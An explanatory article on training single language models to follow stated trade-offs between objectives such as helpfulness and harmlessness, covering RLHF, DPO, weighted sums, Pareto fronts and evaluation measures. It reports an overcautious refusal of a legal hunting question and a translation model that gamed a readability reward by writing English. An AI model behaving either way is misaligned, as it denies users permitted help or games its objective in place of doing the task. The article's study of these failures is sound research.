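# Steering one language model between competing objectives by prompt

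## What is a trade-off request, and why train one model to follow it?

A trade-off request is an instruction that tells a language model how much each of several competing objectives should count in its answer. An objective is a criterion for judging a text, such as helpfulness, harmlessness, brevity or factuality. The request is usually part of the prompt, the text a model receives before it writes, and can be as simple as "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful." Since about 2023, researchers have been training single models to adjust their answers as this request changes.

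In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) used their method, MAESTRO, to train Meta's Llama 2 7B to follow trade-off requests. They asked it, "What are some animals i can hunt for fun?", and changed only the percentages of helpfulness and harmlessness they requested. At 100% helpful, the model listed deer, ducks, geese, turkeys, rabbits, elk, moose and bear, and ended with an enthusiastic remark about spending time outdoors. At 50% each, it gave a shorter list and added advice about local laws, licences and safety. At 100% harmless, it wrote, "I'm sorry, but I can't answer this question."

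The middle answer is interesting because the model wrote a different kind of answer, when it could have met a half-and-half request by answering every second time and refusing otherwise. The last answer is odder, since hunting deer is legal in many places and it is hard to see whom the refusal protects. Lee and colleagues chose the example as an illustration, so we can't tell from it how often the model manages such a graded response.

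### Why objectives conflict

The best early measurements come from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models and chose between two answers at each turn. Some workers asked for help and picked the more helpful answer, while others tried to provoke bad behaviour and picked the more harmful one. The team used these choices to train reward models, which score a text on some objective.

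They then varied the training data from all helpfulness to all harmlessness in steps of 10%, holding the total at 42,000 comparisons. A reward model trained on only one kind of data did far worse than chance on the other kind. It would have scored near chance if the objectives were unrelated, so this result means that features that raise the score on one objective tend to lower it on the other.

Some of this conflict comes from the scorers and the data. When Bai and colleagues gave harmlessness ten times its former weight in training, their smallest reward model (13 million parameters) lost 7.4% of its accuracy on helpfulness, while their largest (52 billion) lost only 1.5%. Their workers always picked the worse answer in provocative conversations, so the data contained little information about what an excellent reply would look like, such as one that explains why the request is dangerous.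 A flat refusal was probably enough for a high score. This is also a likely reason for the refusal in the hunting example, because Lee and colleagues scored harmlessness with a reward model trained on the same Anthropic data.

Better data would not remove the conflict entirely. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a user who asks how to synthesise methamphetamine. Accurate step-by-step instructions would be extremely harmful, but they count as helpful under the paper's definition, which is based only on quality, clarity and relevance.

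Summaries have a milder version of the problem. A longer summary covers more of the original, but a shorter one is quicker to read. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, point out that the better length depends on the trade-off one wants. Their models, trained on human choices, drifted towards longer summaries. Gupta, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Preference Alignment with Online DPO*, tested this trade-off with two scorers. One rated overall summary quality, which favours comprehensive summaries, and the other rated whether the source text supports the summary, which favours concise ones. Lee and colleagues used a different pair of scorers on the same kind of Reddit post and found the two scores nearly independent, so there was little trade-off between them. Whether a trade-off exists therefore depends partly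 on the choice of scorers.

### Training on examples and on judgments

Supervised fine-tuning is the simplest way to shape a model's answers. Developers collect prompts with good answers and train the model to imitate those answers by making them more probable. Stiennon and colleagues note that this method does not distinguish grave errors, such as inventing a fact, from trivial ones, such as choosing one synonym over another.

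A reward model supplies the missing sense of better and worse. The usual recipe assumes that the gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer answer $a$ to answer $b$:

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(a) - r(b))}}$$

A gap of zero means an even chance, and a gap of one means a chance of about 73%. The formula uses only gaps, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary.

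In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm, commonly one named PPO, makes high-scoring answers more probable. A penalty holds the model near its starting point. Training maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the answer, $\pi$ the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning. The KL term measures how far the model's probabilities over answers have drifted from the starting ones, and $\beta$ sets the price of drifting.

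The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the standard reason for the penalty: a model that chases the score alone may exploit the reward model's errors. Stiennon and colleagues add that it deters the model from collapsing into one kind of answer, which matters a good deal for steering, because a model with one kind of answer has nothing to steer between. Practice varies on how large the penalty should be. Lee and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.2 and Gupta and colleagues to 0.01, while Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they could have dropped the term. (Their reward scales differ, so these figures do not compare directly.)

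Direct preference optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, reaches for the same goal without a separate reward model or a reinforcement learning loop. It takes pairs of answers, a preferred $y^+$ and a rejected $y^-$, and minimises

$$-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y^+|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+|x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y^-|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-|x)}\right)$$

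where $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped function as in the preference formula above. The loss falls as the preferred answer gains probability relative to the rejected one, and the pairs that the model currently ranks wrongly push hardest. The starting model remains in both denominators, so the penalty for drift survives in implicit form.

In their usual form, these methods produce a model with one fixed balance between objectives, which users cannot adjust. *One Model for All* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes standard RLHF as committing to a single average preference that the developer chose.

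### Weights, weighted sums and the Pareto front

Preference weights are the dial. They are non-negative numbers that sum to one, written $w = (w_1, \dots, w_n)$, and each states how much one objective matters. The request "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful" corresponds to weights of 0.8 and 0.2. Training needs a single number to maximise, and linear scalarization supplies it by adding up the scores, each multiplied by its weight:

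$$r_w(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, r_i(x,y)$$

The table lists four possible answers to the hunting question, with invented scores between 0 and 1. The last three columns give the weighted sum at three settings, each written with the weight on helpfulness first.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | 90/10 | 50/50 | 10/90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain list | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.83 | 0.55 | 0.27 |
| List with safety advice | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
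| Refusal | 0.10 | 0.95 | 0.19 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
| Vague list | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The plain list scores highest at 90/10, the list with advice at 50/50, and the refusal at 10/90. The vague list scores lower than the list with advice at every setting because it is worse on both objectives.

If we plot the four answers with helpfulness on the horizontal axis and harmlessness on the vertical axis, the plain list is at the lower right and the refusal at the upper left. The list with advice is between them, farther out than a straight line joining the two. These three answers form the Pareto front, where neither objective can improve without the other getting worse. The vague list lies inside the front, so it can still be improved on both objectives at once.

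In research papers, each dot is normally a model's average score over many prompts at one setting of the weights. If every weight is above zero, the best possible model for the weighted sum must lie on the front, since any model that beat it on one objective and matched it on the rest would have a higher sum. However, nobody knows where the true front lies for a language model. Rame, Couairon and colleagues observe in *Rewarded soups* (2023) that better data or a better algorithm could always move it outwards, so a published front is the best that a particular training procedure reached.

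### One model for each preference

The direct way to serve many preferences is to choose a set of reward weights, run RLHF on the weighted sum $r_w$, keep the resulting model, and repeat with new weights. This is called multi-objective RLHF, or MORLHF. It uses the standard RLHF objective, with $r_w$ replacing the single reward. Each model is trained for only one set of weights, so it doesn't need them as input.

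The difficulty is that the number of specialists grows quickly with the number of objectives. With weights in steps of 0.1, two objectives need 11 specialists, one for each setting from 0/100 to 100/0. Three objectives need 66, four need 286 and five need 1,001. A coarser grid saves money but works badly for users whose preferred weights fall between its points. Rame and colleagues cite earlier work in which small changes in preference led to large changes in the best solution, and conclude that the grid has to be fine.

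Lee and colleagues measured the training time for Llama 2 7B with two objectives on A100 graphics processors. Eleven specialists took 101.94 GPU hours, a little over nine each. A company could manage that, so with two objectives and a small model the case against specialists is weaker than the literature suggests. The case gets stronger quickly as the number of specialists grows. At the same rate, 66 would need about 610 GPU hours, and the developer would have to retrain them whenever the base model or a reward model changed, then store them all and load the right one for each user. Researchers also limit how many specialists they train. He and colleagues trained their MORLHF baseline at only five settings, and Rame and colleagues sometimes trained only the equal-weight model for comparison.

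Merging separately trained models reduces the number of training runs to one per objective. A conditioned model takes the objective weights as part of its input and needs only one run in total. In the comparison by Lee and colleagues, that run took 8.95 GPU hours, slightly less than the average run for a specialist.

A conditioned model has a harder task than a specialist. It has to learn every trade-off with one set of parameters, and also learn that a few digits near the start of the prompt should change everything after them. Gupta and colleagues, who train such models, concede that weights in the prompt can guide the outcome but cannot guarantee it.

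### The usual test beds

Most experiments draw on three datasets. HH-RLHF is the Anthropic collection that Bai and colleagues described. BeaverTails, from Ji and colleagues at Peking University, pairs provocative questions with several answers each. Reddit TL;DR consists of posts and short summaries, with human comparisons that Stiennon and colleagues gathered at OpenAI. HH-RLHF and Reddit TL;DR also remain standard in research on other topics. For example, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (2025), a paper on single-objective training, uses both.

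| Dataset | Human comparisons | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | about 118,000 on helpfulness, 44,000 on harmlessness | about 63%, crowdworkers with researchers |
| BeaverTails | 361,903 on each of the two objectives | 62% on helpfulness, 61% on harmlessness, among crowdworkers |
| Reddit TL;DR | 64,832 on overall summary quality | 77%, labelers with researchers |

On the two assistant datasets, then, two people disagree about more than a third of the pairs, which adds noise to every helpfulness or harmlessness score in this field. BeaverTails has rankings of the same answers on both objectives, whereas the helpfulness and harmlessness judgments in HH-RLHF come from separate conversations, so an experimenter needs a reward model to fill in the missing score.

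Papers use different scorers even when they share a dataset. For helpfulness and harmlessness, Lee and colleagues used two reward models that they credit to *Rewards-in-Context* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2024), both built on GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. Gupta and colleagues trained their own on PaLM 2 XS, a small Google model. A classifier that separates funny from unfunny text scores a third objective, humour, and in practice it rewards brief, casual replies. On Reddit TL;DR, one scorer usually rates the summary as a whole and another rates how faithful it is to the post.

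BeaverTails comes with a reward model that scores usefulness and a cost model that scores harm. *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* (2023) uses both, but Lee and colleagues scored their BeaverTails answers with the GPT-2 models trained on Anthropic's data. The two sets of models score on different scales, so the raw harmlessness scores in the two papers cannot be used to rank their methods.

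## What does "60% helpful, 40% harmless" mean?

A request for "60% helpful, 40% harmless" has at least three possible meanings. Most training methods treat the percentages as preference weights, so the best answer is the one with the highest weighted sum of scores. But a user might instead mean them as target levels, about 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, or as a ratio, with a helpfulness score one and a half times the harmlessness score.

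These readings can lead to different answers. The table shows four possible answers to one question, with invented scores between 0 and 1.

| Answer | Helpful | Harmless | Weighted sum at 60/40 | Distance from (0.6, 0.4) | Helpful ÷ harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.62 | 0.36 | 4.50 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| C | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.21 |
| D | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.36 | 1.50 |

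A has the highest weighted sum, narrowly ahead of B. B is closest to the target levels. D matches the ratio of 1.5 exactly but is a poor answer, because B is better on both objectives.

With target levels, an answer can also score too high. B overshoots the harmlessness target by 0.2, so an answer with scores of exactly (0.6, 0.4) would rank above it, although that answer is no more helpful and is less safe. Penalizing overshoot makes little sense for harmlessness, but it makes more sense for length or formality, where a user may want a specific amount.

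The usual fix for the ratio reading is to find the best outcome that has the right proportions. *GaussianPSL* (2025), a paper on general optimization, describes two ways to find it. One penalizes the angle between the results and the requested direction, and the other looks for the point where a ray in that direction meets the Pareto front.

He and colleagues give an example where a ratio is natural. A simulated fisherman can catch fish or gather wood, and earns one point for each item. When they trained agents on weighted sums, one good tended to crowd out the other, and the amounts collected did not match the requested proportions. A user who asked for three fish to every two pieces of wood could fairly complain about the result.

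Unlike a quantity of fish, a reward-model score has an arbitrary zero point. If a developer added 1 to every score in the table, the weighted sums would keep their order, but D's ratio would fall from 1.50 to 1.08, and A, at 1.58, would become the closest match. Ratios between reward-model scores therefore mean little until someone decides where zero is, and the same is true of target levels.

### Weights depend on the scale of the scores

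Adding a constant to one of the scores doesn't change which answer has the highest weighted sum, but multiplying one of the scores can. If a user asks for 50/50, B has the highest sum in the table, at 0.60. If the helpfulness scores are then doubled, A's sum becomes 1.00 and B's 0.90, so A wins. The answers and the request are the same, but doubling the helpfulness scores has the same effect as changing the weights from equal to 2 to 1 in favor of helpfulness.

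Gupta and colleagues rescale each reward to run from roughly 0 to 1 before applying the weights, while Lee and colleagues train their model on the raw scores. "Be 80% harmless" therefore means different things in the two systems.

A common range doesn't settle the matter, because the spread of the scores within that range also counts. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, analysed this for GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that samples a group of answers to each prompt and reinforces those with above-average total scores. They proved that if the rewards are uncorrelated, the correlation between reward $i$ and the training signal is

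$$\frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that reward and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of the total. With two rewards whose standard deviations are 1 and 5, the correlations come to about 0.20 and 0.98. The model would learn almost entirely from the more variable reward, although the sum gives both the same weight.

They saw the effect when they trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small Meta model, to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured accuracy, and the other measured readability and varied more. The model learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing Japanese. For one sentence it produced the English text "Over the past ten years, our lives have changed a lot because of technology", which the readability scorer gave 0.99. GPT-4o-mini preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's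 only 35.6% of the time.

Ichihara and colleagues fixed this by dividing each reward by its standard deviation within the group of sampled answers, and the figure rose to 68.8%. Their experiments weighted the rewards equally and did not involve user requests, but the fix changes what a stated percentage means. The weights now apply to differences relative to the spread among the sampled answers. If all the sampled answers to a question about yogurt are about equally harmless, the division magnifies the tiny differences between them until harmlessness counts as much as helpfulness.

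Weights can also have little effect when one objective is much easier than another. In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained DeepSeek-R1-7B on mathematics problems, with one point for a correct answer and one for staying within 4,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They kept the weight on correctness at 1 and lowered the weight on length from 1 to 0.5, a move from 50/50 to 67/33 in percentages. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the share of overlong answers changed by no more than 1.3 percentage points, because the length point was so easy to earn. The share rose clearly only when they lowered the weight on length to 0.25, which is 80/20.

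Liu and colleagues got smoother behaviour by awarding the length point only when the answer was also correct. Lowering the weight on length then steadily raised the share of overlong answers. They fixed their weights before training and put none in the prompt, so the experiment doesn't test whether a model follows weights stated in a prompt. It does suggest that equal changes in a stated percentage need not produce equal changes in behaviour, even for a model trained separately at each setting.

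### Answers that no weights can reach

Suppose a model can give three answers, with (helpful, harmless) scores of (1, 0), (0.4, 0.4) and (0, 1). None is better than another on both objectives, so all three are on the Pareto front. If the weight on helpfulness is $w$, their weighted sums are $w$, 0.4 and $1-w$. Either $w$ or $1-w$ is always at least 0.5, so the middle answer never has the highest sum.

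The middle answer lies inside the straight line that joins the other two, so the front has a dent, which makes it non-convex. Changing the weight therefore only switches between the two outer answers. Any weight above 50% on helpfulness favours (1, 0), and any weight below 50% favours (0, 1).

The KL penalty, which holds a model near its starting point, softens the switch. Lee and colleagues give the standard formula for the ideal result of training with the penalty:

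$$\pi_w(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r_w(x,y)/\beta}$$

Each answer's original probability is multiplied by a factor that grows with the answer's weighted sum. If the three answers start out equally likely and $\beta$ is 0.2, a 60/40 request gives them probabilities of about 58%, 21% and 21%, and a 50/50 request gives them 38%, 23% and 38%. The probabilities now change smoothly with the requested weights, but the compromise is still never the most likely answer.

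Researchers disagree on whether this limit matters for language models. In *Panacea*, Zhong, Ma and colleagues (2024) trained a single model that takes the weights through its parameters instead of the prompt. They proved that weighted sums recover the entire front if the model can represent every probability distribution over answers and reaches the best possible result for every set of weights. The proof relies on the model's ability to mix its answers. A model that gives answers scoring (1, 0) half the time and (0, 1) the other half averages (0.5, 0.5), which beats (0.4, 0.4) on both objectives, so the dent disappears when we count averages.

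Zhong and colleagues describe their assumptions as easy to satisfy. That seems generous, since it is unclear whether one network can do its best at every setting. Lee and colleagues call the mixing condition an idealization for any single model. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, go further and argue that the relationship between a model's parameters and its scores is so irregular that training with fixed reward weights cannot find all the best trade-offs, so they change the weights during training.

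Even where the proof holds, it may not help the user much. Someone who asks one question at 50/50 gets either a reckless answer or a refusal, and the good average appears only across all users. A user who wanted a moderate answer would reasonably prefer one scoring (0.4, 0.4).

Optimization researchers have an older alternative, Tchebycheff scalarization, which can reach answers in a dent. It starts from an ideal point $z$, made up of the best possible score on each objective, and picks the answer whose worst weighted shortfall from that point is smallest:

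$$\min_y \max_i \; w_i\,(z_i - r_i(x,y))$$

With an ideal point of (1, 1) and a 60/40 request, the largest weighted shortfall is 0.40 for (1, 0), 0.36 for (0.4, 0.4) and 0.60 for (0, 1). The answer at (0.4, 0.4) ranks first because its value is the lowest. Under the same rule, B ranks above A in the earlier table.

The drawback is that someone has to know the ideal point. *GraphAllocBench* (2026), a benchmark for training agents that take preferences as input, found that a smoothed version of the Tchebycheff rule was the most robust on strongly dented fronts, but it had to estimate the ideal point during training. The advantage also depends on the objectives actually conflicting. In *Harmony Harness* (2026), which uses the rule to improve the software around AI agents, one candidate in the last round of a search was best on both objectives, so there was no front left to explore.

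### A preference as a direction

Gu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *ParetoHqD*, define a preference as a direction in the space of scores. They draw a ray from the ideal point, made up of the highest score for each objective in the dataset, through a compromise point $W$:

$$W_i = r_i^{\min} + w_i\,(r_i^{\max} - r_i^{\min})$$

If both scores run from 0 to 1, the ray for a 60/40 request starts at (1, 1) and passes through (0.8, 0.7) and (0.6, 0.4). The closer an answer lies to the ray, the better it fits the request.

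The paper describes the points on a ray as having rewards in a fixed ratio, but this doesn't follow from its formula. The ratio of helpfulness to harmlessness is 1 at the start of the ray, 1.14 at (0.8, 0.7) and 1.5 at (0.6, 0.4). The formula instead fixes the ratio between the shortfalls from the ideal. Harmlessness falls three units short for every two units that helpfulness does, so the percentages determine how the total shortfall is split between the objectives. With two objectives on the same 0-to-1 scale, the points on the ray are exactly those where the two weighted shortfalls in the Tchebycheff rule are equal.

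Gu and colleagues want to fix two problems with weighted sums: the dent, and the fact that very different answers can have the same sum. At 60/40, both (0.9, 0.2) and (0.7, 0.5) come to 0.62, so a training set chosen by weighted sum may mix examples that pull the model in opposite directions. Using a direction instead separates the two answers, because (0.7, 0.5) is 0.03 from the ray and (0.9, 0.2) is 0.36 from it.

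Being close to the ray doesn't guarantee that an answer is good. In the four-answer table, B is 0.11 from the ray, and the weak answer D is only 0.14 away. The method therefore first filters the dataset to keep answers on or near the Pareto front, then fine-tunes Llama 2 7B on the 100 closest to the ray. A second round adds 50 answers that models from the first round wrote. The ray depends on the highest and lowest scores in the dataset, so a single outlier could tilt it.

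Gu and colleagues also counted broken outputs, meaning answers that repeat a phrase more than three times or contain fewer than five words. On the assistant task, 7% of their method's outputs were broken, against 42% for Yang and colleagues' Rewards-in-Context. Most of that gain probably comes from using a small set of good examples rather than from the direction. When they kept the first round but chose the 100 examples by weighted sum, the rate was 6.7%, against 6.1% with the direction. Fine-tuning on the full dataset gave 36%.

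The direction helped spread the results along the front. Examples chosen by weighted sum overlapped heavily between preferences, so the resulting models behaved alike. On a dented front, the weighted sum picked no examples from the dent, but Gu and colleagues had to construct that front from a subset of HH-RLHF because the original dataset's front had no dent. Zhong and colleagues also report convex fronts. The evidence that dents cause problems for language models in practice is still thin, and the ambiguity of equal sums looks like the better argument for a direction. ParetoHqD also trains a separate model for each preference, 11 in these experiments, so it doesn't show whether a single conditioned model could learn to follow a direction.

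### How developers write the request

The request can take several forms, and the wording is a poor guide to the meaning. A model learns whichever reading its training rewards.

Lee and colleagues state the weights in a plain sentence, "Be 80% harmless, 20% helpful", followed by a description of each objective. The percentages are weights because the training reward is a weighted sum. But Lee and colleagues also instruct the model to prefer the objectives with higher weights whenever they conflict. Taken literally, that instruction only ranks the objectives, so 60/40 and 90/10 would mean the same thing. Gupta and colleagues also put the weights in a text prefix and train on a weighted sum.

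He and colleagues put a tag and a number for each reward model before the user's prompt. In training, they use the same numbers both as weights and as target levels for the model's average scores.

**Target reward values.** Rewards-in-Context puts target scores for the answer into the prompt, so a user who thinks in percentages needs a separate rule to convert them into scores.

**Discrete levels.** *Controllable Preference Optimization* (Guo, Cui and colleagues, 2024) uses tags such as "Helpfulness: 5", on a scale from 1 to 5. These are target levels too. Training penalises the gap between the requested level and the achieved one, and maximises any objective that the user leaves out. The levels don't have to add up to a fixed total, so a user can ask for 5 on both helpfulness and harmlessness. Percentages cannot express that request, since more of one always means less of the other.

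Most people would probably rather write "be helpful, but careful" than choose numbers. He and colleagues suggest that a small translation module could turn such instructions into weights. The module would set the weight for "careful", and the user might never see the number.

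## How is obedience to a stated trade-off measured?

Whatever form a request takes, an evaluator has to measure both how good the model's trade-offs are and whether the model delivers the one the user asked for. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other. It might give excellent answers but match them to the wrong requests, giving careful answers to users who want detail and vice versa. Or it might follow every request but give poor answers at every setting.

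The usual test for two objectives runs the same prompts at 11 settings of the weights and plots the average reward-model scores at each setting as one point. He et al. and Lee et al. both use this test, and most of their measures reduce the 11 points to a single number in different ways.

### The quality of the trade-offs

Hypervolume is the size of the region of score space that a set of outcomes dominates, measured from a fixed reference point. Each outcome $r_i$ spans a box whose opposite corner is the reference point $r_{\text{ref}}$, and the measure counts the area that at least one box covers:

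$$\mathrm{HV} = \mathrm{Volume}\Big(\bigcup_{i} [\,r_{\text{ref}},\, r_i\,]\Big)$$

In the earlier table of four answers, A, B and C have (helpful, harmless) scores of (0.9, 0.2), (0.6, 0.6) and (0.2, 0.95). With the reference point at (0, 0), we can compute their hypervolume by adding up the area in vertical strips. From 0 to 0.2 on the helpfulness axis, C's box is the tallest and contributes 0.2 × 0.95 = 0.19. From 0.2 to 0.6, B's box contributes 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24, and from 0.6 to 0.9, A's contributes 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06. The total is 0.49. The weak answer D, at (0.3, 0.2), would add nothing because it lies inside B's box.

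Hypervolume can't measure obedience because its formula contains the outcomes but not the requests. Suppose a model produces outcome A for users who ask for 90% helpfulness, B for those who ask for 50% and C for those who ask for 10%. If the model swapped A and C, people who want helpfulness would get C and people who want caution would get A, but the hypervolume would still be 0.49.

Even as a measure of quality, hypervolume depends on the choice of reference point. A model that produces (0.75, 0.70) whatever the user asks has a hypervolume of 0.53 from the origin, which beats the model with three outcomes. With the reference point at (−1, −1), this rigid model scores 2.98 and the other scores 3.34, because distant reference points favour models with extreme outcomes.

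Lee and colleagues put the reference point slightly below the worst score that any method in the comparison reached on each objective, so adding one bad method can change every method's figure. They report 10.59 for MAESTRO on harmlessness and helpfulness, and He and colleagues report 10.22 for their own method, Multi-Objective Control (MOC). Both methods used Llama 2 7B, but the datasets and the scaling of the scores differ, so the two figures are not comparable.

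Comparisons within one paper can also mislead. On humour and helpfulness, the hypervolume of Rewards-in-Context was 6.7 in He and colleagues' main test and between 16.3 and 16.7 in a second test with randomly drawn weights. They warn against comparing the two tests because, they say, the random weights leave out parts of the front. But leaving out parts of a front lowers its hypervolume, so a different reference point seems a more likely explanation. They give (−3, −3) as the reference point for the second test.

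Hypervolume also depends on the number of settings tested. Removing B from the example lowers it from 0.49 to 0.33, although the model may be no worse. He and colleagues evaluated MOC at 11 settings but their MORLHF specialists at only five, which may explain some of MOC's lead of 10.22 to 9.05 on harmlessness and helpfulness.

He and colleagues also report the spread of the outcomes, which is the average distance between all pairs of points. For A, B and C it is 0.69. On harmlessness and helpfulness, MOC had a spread of 1.60 and the specialists 1.11. The specialists' shorter list of settings probably increased their spread, because a larger share of those settings are extremes, so MOC's lead looks real. Spread helps detect mode collapse, since a model with one kind of output has a spread near zero. However, it also rises if a model writes nonsense at one end of the range, and like hypervolume,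 it doesn't depend on which request produced which outcome.

### Whether the outcomes come in the right order

Kendall's tau does use the requests. It compares two rankings of the same items, here the order of the requested weights and the order of the achieved outcomes. He and colleagues first turn each outcome into a single number, the angle

$$s = 90^\circ - \arctan\frac{b}{a}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the outcome's distances above the reference point on the first and second objectives. The angle grows as the outcome leans towards the first objective. They then look at every pair of settings. A pair is concordant if the setting with more weight on the first objective also has the larger angle, and discordant if it has the smaller one. With $N_c$ concordant pairs, $N_d$ discordant pairs and $n$ settings,

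$$\tau = \frac{N_c - N_d}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,n(n-1)}$$

In the example, with the reference point at the origin, A, B and C have angles of 77, 45 and 12 degrees. If the model produces A when the prompt asks for 90% helpfulness, B at 50% and C at 10%, all three pairs are concordant and tau is 1. Swapping A and B makes one pair discordant, so tau drops to 0.33. Reversing the order of all three gives a tau of −1.

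This tests obedience, but it is an easy test. In He and colleagues' (2026) experiments with Llama 2 7B, MOC and the five specialists scored 1.00 on both pairs of objectives (humour and helpfulness, then harmlessness and helpfulness). Merging separately trained models, as in *Rewarded soups*, scored 1.00 and 0.96. With 11 settings, a score of 0.96 means that one pair out of 55 was in the wrong order. Only Rewards-in-Context was clearly behind, at 0.78 and 0.91. He and colleagues describe MOC as significantly better than all the other methods on this measure, which is hard to reconcile with its tie with the specialists.

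A perfect score is less likely to occur by chance when there are more outcomes to sort. Five outcomes in random order have a probability of 2/5!, or 1.7%, of being perfectly sorted, forwards or backwards. For 11 outcomes, the probability is 2/11!, about one in 20 million. These are the p-values in the paper. They mean that MOC's order is very unlikely to be luck, but not that its steering is more precise than the specialists'.

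Tau saturates because it ignores the distances between outcomes. A model with outcomes of (0.61, 0.60), (0.60, 0.60) and (0.60, 0.61) also scores 1, though no user would notice the difference between its settings. A model that stays near one extreme for ten settings and jumps to the other at the eleventh scores 1 too, provided the ten are in order. The angle also ignores quality, since (0.06, 0.06) has the same angle from the origin as (0.6, 0.6). A low tau is good evidence that a model isn't following the request, but a tau of 1 shows only that its outcomes are in the right order.

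### What each user gets by their own weights

Lee and colleagues use the requested weights to value the outcome. If $J(w)$ is the list of average scores when the request is $w$, then the weighted sum $s_w = w \cdot J(w)$ is the return to a user with those weights. They summarise it in three ways over the set $W$ of tested settings:

$$\mathrm{IP} = \frac{1}{|W|}\sum_{w \in W} s_w, \qquad \mathrm{MSR} = \min_{w \in W} s_w, \qquad \mathrm{PGAP} = \max_{w \in W} s_w - \min_{w \in W} s_w$$

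The inner product (IP) is the average return, the minimum scalarized return (MSR) is the lowest return for any preference, and the preference gap (PGAP) is the difference between the highest and lowest returns across preferences. Higher is better for IP and MSR, and lower is better for PGAP.

The table shows every measure for three invented models at settings of 90%, 50% and 10% helpfulness. The obedient model produces A, B and C in that order, the reversed model produces C, B and A, and the rigid model produces (0.75, 0.70) every time. The reference point is the origin.

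| Measure | Obedient | Reversed | Rigid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypervolume | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.53 |
| Spread | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Kendall's tau | 1 | −1 | undefined |
| Inner product | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| Minimum scalarized return | 0.60 | 0.27 | 0.71 |
| Preference gap | 0.28 | 0.33 | 0.04 |

Reversing the requests halves the inner product, so it does respond to obedience. But the rigid model, which ignores the request, scores within 0.04 of the obedient one and beats it on hypervolume and both worst-case measures. Lee and colleagues warn that the gap can be small when a model ignores the request, and they read the inner product together with the minimum return and the plot of the front. In this example the minimum return would not have helped, and only the plot, the spread or tau would have shown that the rigid model ignores the request.

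A gap of zero is not the right target, because even a perfect set of specialists would usually have a nonzero gap. The best achievable weighted sum tends to be higher when the weights strongly favor one objective than when they are balanced and the model has to compromise.

In practice, the measures can also disagree on whether a method ranks first or last. On Reddit summaries, Lee and colleagues found that Panacea, the method of Zhong and colleagues, had the highest inner product of the five methods they tabulated (0.67), but also the lowest hypervolume (0.79), the lowest minimum return (−0.62) and the largest gap (3.14). Its best-served preference had a return of about 2.5, so very high scores at one end probably raised the average.

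It would be better to compare the conditioned model with a specialist, meaning a model trained only for the same weights. If their returns at 70/30 are close, little is lost by sharing one model. Lee and colleagues point out that the largest such shortfall over the tested settings can be measured, and use it to judge how far their theoretical assumptions hold. This comparison allows for the natural dip in the middle, but it requires training the specialists, which conditioned models are meant to avoid. Lee and colleagues include specialists in their plots but not in their tables of these four measures.

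These figures are all calculated from averages over many prompts, so a model that gives everyone a moderate answer can score the same as one that answers half its users recklessly and refuses the rest.

### Distance from a stated goal

Chang, Schnabel and colleagues (2025) measure each text separately in *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation*. A user supplies a text and asks for changes to some of its properties, such as "make this harder to read", and the evaluator compares the rewritten text with the goal. They score four properties by fixed rules: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each score runs from 0 to 1, so each text is a point in a four-dimensional space.

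Let $z_0$ be the original text, $z^*$ the goal and $\hat z$ the result. The steering error is the straight-line distance between the goal and the result:

$$\text{steering error} = \lVert z^* - \hat z \rVert$$

Chang and colleagues then split the miss into a part along the direction that the user requested and a part at right angles to it. If $e = z^* - \hat z$ is the miss and $u$ is an arrow of length one pointing from the original to the goal, the two parts are

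$$\text{miscalibration} = \frac{|e \cdot u|}{\lVert z^* - z_0 \rVert}, \qquad \text{orthogonality} = \frac{\lVert e - (e \cdot u)\,u \rVert}{\lVert \hat z - z_0 \rVert}$$

Miscalibration measures how far the model overshot or undershot the requested change to the text, in the requested direction, as a share of that requested change. Orthogonality measures side effects as a share of the change the model actually made.

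Suppose a text scores 0.2 on both reading difficulty and formality. The user wants difficulty raised to 0.6 and formality unchanged, so the goal is (0.6, 0.2), and the model produces a text that scores (0.5, 0.5).

1. The miss is (0.1, −0.3), and its length, the steering error, is 0.32.
2. The requested change was 0.4 in difficulty. The result falls 0.1 short, so miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
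3. The unrequested change in formality is 0.3. The text moved 0.42 in total, so orthogonality is 0.3/0.42 = 0.71.

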